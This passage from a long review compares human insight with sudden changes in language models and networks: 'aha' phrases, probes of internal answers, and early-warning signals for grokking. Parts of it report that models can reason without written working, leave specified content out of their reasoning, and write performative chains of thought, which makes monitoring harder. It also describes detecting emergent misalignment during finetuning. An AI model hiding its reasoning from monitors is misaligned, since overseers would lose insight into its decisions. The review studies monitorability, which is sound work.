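The human studies show that a sudden change in behaviour can come from a gradual process, so behaviour alone can't show whether the process behind it was sudden. This also applies to networks, where a jump in scores doesn't by itself show a sudden change inside. Just over half of the unaided matchstick solvers shifted their gaze gradually, but that proportion is not an estimate of how many jumps in AI scores have a gradual cause.

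A matchstick solver works on one problem for a few minutes, while a language model's weights change over billions of tokens. The solver also begins with a lifetime of knowledge and has to give up an assumption about plus signs, whereas a network with random weights has no such assumption. The models that Zhao and colleagues made from Qwen2.5 are a little more like the solver, because they kept most of what Qwen2.5 had already learned.

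Studies of networks differ most from studies of people in the experiments they allow. A psychologist can't make someone forget the matchstick trick and watch them discover it again, and can't be sure whether a slow shift of gaze reflects restructuring or a search that follows restructuring. A researcher with a small network can rerun its training 200 times, stop at any point and remove the part that seems responsible. With the largest models, repeated training costs too much, and outsiders often can't see the weights. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't even query several of the models with reported jumps, because their developers kept them private.

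## Whether a language model's "aha" marks a change in its reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in one such model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek had made R1-Zero by further training a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the rewards depended only on the accuracy and format of the model's output. During training, R1-Zero began to reconsider its earlier steps, often after words such as "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) quotes the best-known example: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment".

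People have concluded from this that such phrases appeared suddenly during training, and that they mark a real change of approach within a single answer. The second claim is the closer parallel to a person's aha over a single puzzle.

### Where "wait" comes from

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the model DeepSeek started from already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in a fair number of its answers to 500 maths problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning did not create the phrases. An earlier pilot study had found self-reflection in the starting models that other groups used to imitate R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected more often than its starting model, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

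*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through 120 models and checkpoints. Eighteen of the models were produced by reinforcement learning on a base model that hardly ever wrote the word. Their maths accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of them still wrote "wait" less than once in 20,000 tokens. Of 14 models trained on examples of written-out reasoning, 13 began using the word. In the open model OLMo-3, "wait" was almost absent after pretraining and appeared about four times per thousand tokens after the next stage, whose data included such examples. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to a peak of 17 per thousand.

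So the word usually comes from training data, and reinforcement learning sometimes makes it more frequent. The habit of rechecking may have a different origin, since *Understanding Aha Moments* mentions a model that learned to correct itself without announcing it in this way. There is little sign that the habit starts suddenly either. *SRPO* (2025) reports that rechecking and backtracking gradually became more frequent during another reinforcement learning run.

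### Whether a change of approach helps

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* tests the second claim on more than a million answers. The researchers trained three small models by reinforcement learning. They studied the smallest, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on cryptic crossword clues, 500 maths problems and sliding-block puzzles. At each of 20 checkpoints, this model answered every problem eight times at each of four levels of randomness. Another language model, GPT-4o, then counted a shift when an answer contained both a cue such as "wait" and an actual change of strategy.

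About 6.3% of all answers contained a shift in reasoning, and these shifts did not become more common or more helpful during training. In the smallest model, 2.57% of answers with a shift were right, compared with 16.44% of answers without one.

That comparison makes shifts look worse than they were. About 83% of the shifts came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without one. On the maths problems, 14% of answers with a shift were right, compared with 33% of those without. The gap shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared answers to the same problem. Much of the gap therefore arose because shifts were more common on hard problems. Crossword answers with a shift were right more often than those without (20% against 10%), but that difference wasn't reliable in comparisons of answers to the same clue.

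The 8-point gap counts against the idea that a shift in approach usually signals a breakthrough. But even a gap that size doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because a bad start could make both a shift and a wrong answer more likely.

The researchers also ran the model again with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Maths accuracy rose from 32% to 41%, with about 50,600 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. A second attempt without the added line might also have helped, so the wording itself may have contributed little to the gain.

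### Making the model answer early

A shift in the text may not coincide with a shift in the answer the model would give. To check, researchers can cut the text off and make the model answer immediately. Smith and Kounios used a similar method with people solving anagrams, but with a model, researchers can restart from every sentence of the same attempt. Researchers can also train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity.

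*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) applied both methods to DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, and to OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It also used another language model to read the text so far and judge whether it had reached an answer. On exam questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed anything. In one case, the probe gave the final answer a probability of over 90% at the first step, while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

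Boppana and colleagues then examined steps where the text announced a realisation, reconsidered something or backtracked. The probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of R1's 522 answers to the exam questions. Steps of these three kinds made up 2.0% of those answers and 4.5% of the rest. Realisations alone made up 0.4% and 0.9%. The phrases are therefore somewhat connected to the model's internal uncertainty. But they also appear when the answer isn't changing, so the paper's summary that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts is too strong.

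The timing was even less consistent. On the exam questions, R1 was about twice as likely to write a reconsideration in the ten steps after the probe's confidence moved by 20 points, but this did not hold on the science questions. In GPT-OSS, the phrases tended to come before the internal shift. These patterns also changed when the researchers used a different window or threshold. An "aha" in the text is some evidence that the question was hard for the model, but poor evidence of when its answer changed.

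### How abruptly the answer arrives

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a model's reasoning and recorded the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its preferred answer. In 3,119 answers to maths problems by a smaller GPT-OSS model, the largest rise in confidence after one sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The model often then wrote words of doubt and rechecked its work, but this hardly affected the answer. On a harder set of problems, altering a fifth of the numbers in the text up to the decisive sentence left the answer unchanged in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when a fifth of the later numbers were altered.

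Converting scores to probabilities exaggerates jumps. Suppose the score for the eventual answer is 6 points behind its only rival, then 2 behind, then 2 ahead, then 6 ahead. The three steps are equal, but the usual conversion gives probabilities of about 0.2%, 12%, 88% and 99.8%, so the middle rise is 6.5 times each of the others. Still, no single rise would stand out like this if the score had crept up over fifty sentences, so the scores in these models probably did change a lot within a sentence or two.

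An answer can also become available suddenly after steady work. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on 12 tasks. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. The model made progress with every digit it counted, but a probe for the answer can't detect that progress, because even a count that is nine-tenths finished can't be used to predict whether the total will be even or odd.

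The pattern differs on other tasks. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that, of the school maths problems small models eventually got right, they could answer under 5% correctly after their first step, and that accuracy rose gradually over later steps. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe could barely read a model's decision three-quarters of the way through its reasoning, but could read it almost perfectly at the end. The researchers took no measurements in between, so the rise could have been sudden or spread over the last quarter.

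Language models sometimes make a decision before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use an external tool. Pushing the model's internal activity toward the opposite decision flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning it then wrote often justified the new choice. This intervention is stronger evidence than the prediction.

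Even an accurate probe can be misleading on its own. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested probes just before a model named a wrong candidate for the first time. In 97% of cases, the probes identified the candidate the model was about to name, but they identified its final answer in only 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance. A probe that succeeds just before the model writes its answer may be detecting the next word rather than a settled decision. This doesn't undermine every early reading, since the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate with a different model, task and type of probe.

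### A maze that appears all at once

In *TACIT*, Medeiros (2026) reports an even steeper jump in a network that uses no language. The network has 20 million parameters and gradually turns a picture of a maze into the same picture with the solution marked in red. Medeiros ran it on 20 mazes in 50 steps each and measured how much of the correct path had appeared. None of the path had appeared 68% of the way through. About a quarter had appeared at 70%, and 99.6% had appeared at 72%. Medeiros compares this to a eureka moment and suggests that the real problem-solving happens before any of the path appears.

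The same paper contains signs of much earlier progress. A faint pink often appeared along the whole path before the 30% mark. Running the network in 5 steps instead of 100 produced paths that were almost as accurate. The jump also came at exactly the same point in all 20 mazes, which would be strange if it marked when the network solved each one.

The training method suggests a simpler explanation. Medeiros trained the network on blends of the unsolved picture $x_0$ and the solved picture $x_1$:

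$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1.$$

A square on the path starts white and ends red, so its green and blue light should fade steadily from full brightness to nothing. At $t = 0.7$, 30% of that light is left. If the measurement counts a square as red only when less than about 30% is left, a network that had the whole path from its first step would score zero until about $t = 0.7$ and almost 100% soon afterwards, in every maze.

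A researcher could check this directly by applying the network's first output in full, because the output at each step is a direction of change for the whole picture. If the path appeared, the network would have found it before the silent period began.

The solution would then have formed within a single pass through the network's eight layers, where the published curve can't show it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines language models at this finer scale. The probability of the answer was near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and often increased sharply near the end. Removing the part of the activity that pointed towards the answer changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases, so that activity helped determine the answer.

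### Reports by people and text by models

People seem to infer that they've had an aha moment partly from cues such as how easily the answer came, and models write "wait" largely because their training data contained it. Either the feeling or the word can be informative even if it doesn't reflect the process that produced it. Kou and colleagues tested how informative "wait" and similar words are by inserting an arithmetic error into some solutions and letting the model continue. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of these words better distinguished faulty solutions from correct ones, but the model also used them more readily when there was no error.

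A model produces each new token from everything written so far, so writing "wait" can cause a change in its reasoning as well as follow one. This might be why the phrases came before the internal shifts in GPT-OSS.

The text may also reveal less as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Pachocki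 and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link better reasoning without written text to better pretraining and some changes in model design.

A model that can do this much unwritten work could reach an answer, or replace one answer with another, without writing "wait". Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although AISI's tests don't show how often they do so in ordinary use. A missing "aha" is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Boppana and colleagues found a related difference between large and small models on the exam questions. A probe could read the full-sized DeepSeek-R1's final answer with high accuracy at the start of the text, but did little better than chance on a 1.5-billion-parameter version.

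## Warning signs before human insights

Matchstick solvers began to look more at the plus sign about 25 seconds before they answered, but only an observer who already knew the solution could use this as a warning. The theory of critical transitions, from physics and ecology, predicts signs that don't depend on the problem. Critical transitions are abrupt shifts from one stable state to another. The theory predicts that a state recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears the point where it disappears. If an insight is such a shift, the solver's behaviour should become more erratic beforehand.

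### A valley that grows shallower

A ball sits at the bottom of a valley while small random kicks push it around. If the sides are steep, the ball rolls back quickly after each kick. If the valley slowly grows shallower, the ball takes longer to return, which is called critical slowing down. New kicks then arrive before the ball has recovered from the old ones, so it wanders farther. Eventually one side of the valley disappears and the ball rolls away.

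Researchers usually look for two signs of this, as Masuda (2026) explains in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*. One is rising variance, the average squared distance of the measurements from their mean. The other is a rising correlation between successive measurements, because a ball that recovers slowly is still close to where it was a moment ago. If the kicks are weak and the ball returns at a rate $k$ times its distance from the bottom, then

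$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2k}, \qquad \text{correlation} = e^{-k\,\Delta t},$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the kicks and $\Delta t$ is the time between measurements.

The earlier equation for a switch between two stable states, here $dY/dt = \alpha + 3Y - Y^3$, shows when these signs appear as the push $\alpha$ rises towards 2. The lower state disappears at $\alpha = 2$.

| Push $\alpha$ | Resting state $Y$ | Recovery rate $k$ | Variance, compared with the start | Correlation ($\Delta t = 0.1$) |
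|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.00 | 9.0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.67 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 0.89 |
| 1.99 | −1.06 | 0.35 | 25 | 0.97 |

Most of the warning comes close to the jump. The variance grows about eightfold as $\alpha$ moves through the first 97.5% of the distance to the jump, then triples over the next 2%.

### Mathematicians at the blackboard

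Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, looked for such signs in six mathematicians. Each worked alone at a blackboard on two problems from the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest whose median score is usually 0 or 1 out of 120. An earlier paper on the same recordings, *Mathematical insights as novel connections* (Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues, 2022), gives the problems. One is to prove that, among any twelve numbers between 1 and 12, three are the side lengths of an acute triangle.

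A coder who did not know the hypothesis noted each time a mathematician's attention shifted from one inscription, such as an equation or a diagram, to another. Signs of a shift included writing, pointing, looking and erasing. The coder recorded 4,653 shifts in 14 sessions, including pilot work with a seventh mathematician. A second coder used exclamations such as "aha" and "ohhhhhh, I see" to identify 24 insights in the 12 main sessions, which lasted just over four hours in total.

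Variance needs numbers, and a shift from an equation to a diagram isn't a number. The researchers therefore used surprisal, which measures how improbable an event is:

$$h = -\log_2 P.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the shift, estimated from the mathematician's own shifts over the previous 60 seconds. A shift that was certain to happen has a surprisal of 0 bits. One with a probability of a half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

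One mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers. From the line, she usually turned to a nearby list of numbers, a shift with an average surprisal of 1.2 bits. About 30 seconds before one of her insights, she turned instead to a triangle on the opposite side of the board. That shift had a probability of 0.11, or a surprisal of about 3.2 bits.

Across the main sessions, surprisal averaged 1.23 bits just before an insight, 1.25 just after and 1.07 at other times. The difference before insights was statistically reliable (p < 0.01) but small, equivalent to the probability of a typical shift falling from about 48% to 43%. On average, surprisal began to climb more than two minutes before the exclamation, peaked after it and then dropped steeply.

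A change in how often the mathematicians shifted between inscriptions could have produced some of this rise. A first shift from the line to the triangle counts as roughly one in 20 if a mathematician has left the line 20 times in the past minute, but as one in five if she has left it only five times. To rule out this explanation, the researchers shuffled the order of the inscriptions within each session 500 times, keeping the times of the shifts and the number of visits to each inscription the same. The rise before insights was larger than the shuffled data would usually produce (p = 0.03), and the rise after them was clearer (p < 0.01).

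Pace therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. But shuffling also breaks up any long spells of predictable or erratic work that have nothing to do with insight. If the data contain such spells, a difference this large could arise by chance more often than it does in the shuffled sessions. A stricter test would keep the real sequence of shifts and place the 24 insights at random times.

### A model in which confusion disappears

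Tabatabaeian and colleagues illustrate their reasoning with a model in which understanding, $U$, runs from 0 (total misconception) to 1 (perfect understanding):

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \gamma\,\frac{(1-U)^2}{0.1^2+(1-U)^2} - U(1-U).$$

The first term, scaled by $\gamma$, represents the drive towards new ideas, and the second represents the tendency to stick with the initial idea. The model also adds random noise. In each of 24 simulated sessions, $\gamma$ rose steadily from 0.1 to 0.3. The confused state disappears when $\gamma$ reaches 0.26, and $U$ rose rapidly to nearly 1 around that point.

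The simulated mathematician moves among 25 inscriptions. The model blends two random sets of probabilities for these moves, one for complete confusion and one for complete understanding, in proportion to $U$. As $\gamma$ approached 0.26, understanding fluctuated more and the moves became harder to predict. Surprisal averaged 0.86 bits just before an insight and 0.75 at other times.

The model shows how a hidden loss of stability could become visible in someone's behaviour. The researchers say it isn't meant as a psychologically realistic account of insight. They borrowed the equation's form from ecology because it switches between two states. They also made $\gamma$ rise in every run, so the simulations can't show that anything similar rises in a real mathematician.

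Surprisal can also rise in this model simply because the confused resting state shifts. Without noise, that state has a $U$ of about 0.11 when $\gamma$ is 0.1, and about 0.5 just before it disappears. By then, the moves are an even blend of the confused and enlightened patterns, which is often harder to predict than either pattern alone. Suppose a confused mathematician always goes from a diagram to a list, and an enlightened one always goes from the diagram to a triangle. The average surprisal of that move is 0.5 bits when $U$ is 0.11 and 1 bit when $U$ is 0.5, even if $U$ doesn't fluctuate. Rising surprisal could therefore reflect gradual progress as well as a loss of stability.

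### Whether the rise comes before the insight

The mathematicians may have had their ideas before they spoke. Suppose one of them sees a connection 30 seconds before saying "aha". Her shifts then follow a new pattern, which is improbable given the previous minute, so surprisal rises after the insight but before the exclamation. In 2022, Tabatabaeian and colleagues treated the minute on each side of the exclamation as a period of insight, partly because insight can begin before people voice it. The 2025 article interprets the rise before the exclamation as an early warning.

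A delay of a few seconds is plausible but too short to explain a rise that starts two minutes ahead. Because the curve averages over all the insights, a few with much longer delays might explain it.

The mathematicians may also have been searching for new connections on purpose. In the 2022 paper, they added a new inscription in only 3.5% of their interactions in the minute before an insight, compared with 7.4% at times away from insights. So most of the unusual shifts must have linked things that were already on the board, as a deliberate search would. According to Scientific American's *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings*, it is unclear whether an emerging idea made the solvers connect distant parts of the board, or whether frustrated solvers found an idea by looking for connections. In the same article, Cristopher Moore, a physicist and mathematician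 who was not involved in the study, suggests combining the statistics with detailed interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking.

If frustration is the cause, erratic shifts should also appear when a mathematician is stuck and no insight follows. Critical slowing down predicts, more specifically, that a mathematician close to an insight will take longer to return to her usual pattern after an unusual shift. Surprisal corresponds to variance and doesn't measure this recovery. The researchers have published their data, so it might be possible to test this with the recordings.

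### Movements, pupils and gaze in other tasks

Stephen, Dixon and Isenhower (2009) looked for similar signs in finger movements. They showed people a set of interlocking gears, told them which way the first one turned and asked which way the last would turn. People began by tracing the motion from gear to gear with a finger. Later, many noticed that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so they could alternate directions from one gear to the next. *Increase in Mutual Information During Interaction with the Environment Contributes to Perception* describes how the researchers looked for stretches in which a finger movement closely repeated an earlier one.

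Entropy, a measure of disorder, increases as the lengths of these stretches become more varied. It is 0 if all the stretches are equally long, and 1 bit if half have one length and half another. Entropy rose and then fell before people discovered the alternation, according to Vásquez-Pinto, Morales-Bader and colleagues (2023), in *The nonlinearity of pupil diameter fluctuations in an insight task*. When the researchers added randomness to the task, more people discovered the alternation, and they did so sooner.

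That second result comes from an intervention, so it suggests that disturbance can help bring about a new strategy, as kicks can help a ball out of a shallow valley. But critics object that the gear task doesn't involve real insight, since people can solve the problems from the start and never reach an impasse.

Vásquez-Pinto and colleagues therefore tried a harder puzzle with 67 children aged 6 to 12. The children had to move two of eight coins so that every coin touched three others, which requires stacking coins. The researchers measured the entropy of changes in pupil size over each child's last two minutes. This entropy was lower on average in the 24 children who solved the puzzle than in the 43 who didn't (p = 0.002). The article sometimes describes the solvers as having higher entropy, but its measurements show the reverse.

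This doesn't support the gear result, although eye pupils and fingers may behave differently. The comparison is also weak because the solvers took about six minutes on average, while the others kept trying for about 20. The researchers were therefore comparing children who were about to succeed with children who may have been tired or bored.

Chen and Krajbich's *Epiphany learning, attention and arousal* uses a game in which the best strategy is simple but easy to miss. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 10, and the one closer to 0.9 times their average wins. If they choose 4 and 8, the average is 6 and the target is 5.4, so 4 wins. The lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice. In the study, 59 people played 30 rounds against choices from a database. They could commit to a number at any time, which ended their chance to learn. Live Science's *Your Eyes Reveal When You're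 About to Have a Flash of Insight* reports that 42% committed to 0, 37% committed to another number and 20% never committed.

The people who later committed to 0 were already looking at 0 and other low numbers more than the rest were, even in rounds where they chose something else. Their pupils also widened when they saw the result of each round, but only until they committed. This is good evidence that they were learning before their choices showed it. The learning may still have been conscious, because someone who looks at 0 may already be considering it.

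Tayag quotes Krajbich in *Scientists Can Predict Your "Eureka" Moment Before You Have It* as saying that players who often looked back at the same number in the first few rounds had their epiphany sooner. But Chen and Krajbich found this link only among the people who eventually committed to 0. An observer in the fourth round wouldn't know who those people were, so they couldn't predict from the number of second looks alone when an epiphany would come, or whether one would. The pupil measurements might help, since they separated the people who found 0 from the others. *Computational modeling of epiphany learning* reports that a model of gradually accumulating evidence fitted the choices, gaze and pupils of the people who found 0, but did not always fit those of the rest.

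### From hindsight to a forecast

Tabatabaeian and colleagues aligned their data to insights they had already identified, so their results show what tends to happen before an insight. Predicting insights requires knowing how often erratic behaviour is followed by one. The article gives average surprisal but no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how often that happens.

The difference matters because insights were rare. With 24 of them in about 245 minutes, only about one minute in ten came just before an insight. Suppose an alarm went off in 60% of those minutes and 30% of the others. It would go off before about 14 insights and give about 66 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be right. This would be a problem for the computer that Tabatabaeian suggests to Scientific American, which would track mouse or eye movements to avoid interrupting someone close to a breakthrough.

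A fair test would set the alarm's threshold using some of the mathematicians, then count hits and false alarms in the others. This would test whether the alarm can forecast insights, though with only six people the result would still be uncertain.

Warning signs can be hard to interpret even in simulations, where researchers know exactly when a state disappears. Researchers often judge a warning sign by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that reaches 1 when the sign rises at every step towards the transition. Masuda shows that τ can also be high when noise grows stronger but no transition is coming. He proposes a method that raises an alarm only when variance rises faster and faster, as the theory predicts (see the table above), rather than in a straight line.

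In 100 simulations of one system with two stable states, Masuda's method gave a warning every time before the lower state disappeared. Its estimates of when this would happen were less reliable, and the earliest warnings predicted the transition much too soon. The method also used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 steps towards the transition, whereas the mathematicians made fewer than 20 shifts a minute.

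### Jumps that the theory says will come without warning

The signs depend on the valley becoming shallower. If the valley keeps its shape and an unusually strong kick throws the ball out, $k$ stays the same, so variance and correlation stay level and give no warning of the jump. Ersoy and Wiesner describe a jump of this kind in their account of noise-driven escape in neural networks. Noise can also cause a jump while the valley is becoming shallower, as Masuda notes, and the signs then have less time to develop.

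A chance remark or a glance at the right part of the board might trigger a person's insight. Löwe and colleagues' coloured-dot experiment gives a small hint that chance may matter, because the delays before people switched strategy did not differ reliably from a random spread over the available time (p = 0.11). Random triggers could produce that pattern, but so could people learning gradually at different speeds, and a sample of 49 is too small to rule out a moderate departure from a random spread.

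The opposite error occurs when the kicks get stronger but the valley stays the same. Doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the variance, although the ball recovers as quickly as before. The correlation between successive measurements doesn't change, so a researcher who measures both variance and correlation can tell stronger kicks from a weakening state. With surprisal alone, a mathematician about to have an insight could look the same as one restlessly trying one thing after another.

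## Warning signs during a training run

Researchers monitoring a training run can observe much more than someone watching a mathematician at a blackboard. They also have a practical reason to look for warning signs. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, if a little more training can add an ability, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one.

### What counts as a warning

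A warning has to rely on data that exist when the alarm goes off. The restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues can't serve as a warning because it depends on the finished network. A warning also needs a stated lead time (the interval between the alarm and the jump) and a false-alarm rate (the share of runs without a jump in which the alarm goes off). It should also do better than simple alternatives, such as watching the loss or expecting the jump at the usual time.

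False alarms matter most when jumps are rare. Suppose a developer monitors 1,000 skills during a training run, and 20 of them will jump. An alarm that catches 90% of the jumps and goes off for 5% of the other skills gives 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its warnings are correct. If the 5% applies to each checkpoint instead of the whole run, and errors are independent, then over 100 checkpoints the alarm would go off at least once for 99% of the skills that never jump.

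Researchers can measure false alarms only in runs or skills that never jump, and they need a fair number of these cases. If an alarm never goes off in ten such runs, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

An accurate detector can also give its warning too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes meant to detect when a language model gets stuck in a loop as it writes. On the model Mistral, the probes detected 99% of the loops but gave advance warning of fewer than half.

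Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found a similar gap during training. They further trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on material such as risky financial advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Every ten steps, they measured how far the model's internal activity had moved along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the bad behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, with an average lead of 0.4 steps.

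### Signals from the loss and the weights

One proposed warning sign, strong oscillation in the loss early in training, can be detected from the training loss alone. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on modular arithmetic and permutations, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They measured how strongly the loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. The settings with strong early oscillations were largely those whose networks generalised within 10,000 steps. In one run, the network generalised at about step 7,000, more than 6,000 steps after the signal was available.

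The oscillations give some indication of whether a network will grok, but not when. Notsawo and colleagues compared networks trained with different settings, so the learning rate and weight decay alone might have predicted the outcome just as well. High learning rates increased the oscillations without necessarily producing grokking. The study did not test whether changing the oscillations themselves changes the outcome, so they may be a symptom rather than a cause.

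In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measures the curvature of the loss by checking whether the order of two updates matters. Suppose a weight is at 0. One batch of examples pulls it towards 1, another pulls it towards −1, and each update moves it a tenth of the remaining distance. Using the first batch and then the second moves the weight to 0.1 and then −0.01, while the reverse order moves it to −0.1 and then 0.01. The results differ because each pull depends on where the weight is. Xu divides the distance between the two results by the product of the two initial step sizes, which here gives 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 2.

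Xu's alarm goes off when this measure exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the rise came 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. The newer experiments use two other tasks. In one, a network of about 1.5 million parameters turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions. In the other, a network of about 150,000 parameters tracks how deeply brackets are nested. On the command task, the alarm went off before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, by 800 to 112,000 steps. On the bracket task, the lead ranged from 200 to 65,000 steps.

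However, an alarm set for step 1,000 could have done about as well, since all 12 command runs grokked at step 1,700 or later. Xu also reports that the lead grows slightly faster than the time to grokking, as a power law with an exponent of 1.18 on the command task. The alarm's lead would be 1,000 steps for a run that groks at step 2,000 and 99,000 for one that groks at step 100,000, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.17.

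Xu's alarm also barely distinguished fast runs from slow ones. In three bracket runs with the same learning rate, it went off at step 200 every time, but grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The alarm may also go off when no grokking follows. In the modular-arithmetic work, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold even in control runs that didn't grok, and the alarm requires only a tenfold rise.

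Xu tested whether the curvature causes grokking by disturbing the training. On the bracket task, one large push in a direction that increased the curvature measure brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. The same kind of push prevented grokking on the command task and had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing the part of each update that lay outside the network's main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. So that part of the update matters, but suppressing it also removes some of the training, which could delay grokking regardless of the curvature.

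There is better causal evidence for the overall size of the weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, use it to predict how long a network will take to generalise after it has memorised its training examples:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

Here $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the sum of the squared weights at memorisation, $V_\star$ is the value of that sum at which test accuracy rises, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, and $\kappa$ is a correction measured for each network design. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 1$, $\kappa = 0.252$, $V_{\text{mem}}$ of about 11,900 and $V_\star = 2{,}501$, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

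After calibrating the formula on one group of settings, the researchers predicted the delays in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%. Those delays covered a 41-fold range. Chance alone makes delays vary by about 20% between runs with identical settings, so the formula mostly predicts the typical delay for a given setting. It also assumes that the network will grok.

When Truong and colleagues froze the size of the weights or removed weight decay just after memorisation, none of six networks grokked, while all three networks left alone did. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks held at a fixed weight size do grok, but that the delay grows exponentially with that size. The six networks might therefore have grokked with much more training. In both experiments, changing the signal changed the timing of grokking, so the evidence for a causal role is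 much more convincing for weight size than for curvature.

### Signals from a network's representations

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks at how a network arranges examples internally. ILDR groups unseen examples by their right answers, then compares the distance between groups with the spread within them:

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between group centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own centre}}.$$

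If the centres are 4 units apart and each example lies 2 units from its own centre, ILDR is 16/4 = 4. If the examples move to 1 unit from their own centres, it rises to 16.

The alarm goes off when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of a small transformer on multiplication modulo 97, it went off an average of 950 steps before accuracy on unseen examples passed 95%, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. An alarm based on the size of the weights went off an average of 450 steps after that point.

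The comparison leaves out an obvious baseline, accuracy on the same unseen examples. In another five runs, Golwala recorded accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. In four of them, accuracy was already between 32% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing. Much of the lead may therefore be the time accuracy takes to climb to 95%, and an alarm set at 10% accuracy might go off almost as early. The lead also depends on the amount of training data. With half the multiplication table, the alarm coincided with grokking, and with 40% it came 500 steps after grokking.

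Golwala also changed the learning rate or weight decay for 500 steps after the alarm. Increasing either brought grokking forward by roughly 600 steps on average, while cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it from about step 5,600 to step 16,300. This shows that the settings affect grokking, but not that ILDR does, because Golwala did not change ILDR independently. Golwala also did not measure a false-alarm rate, which would require runs that never grok.

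*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tracks RankMe, an estimate of how many directions a network's activity uses on a task. If the activity is spread equally over only two directions, RankMe is 2. In six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. The networks learned hard tasks, such as multiplication, only after that. They learned easy tasks during or soon after the fall, so RankMe gave no useful warning of them. In Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the warning came about 49,000 steps before the model learned a logical deduction test.

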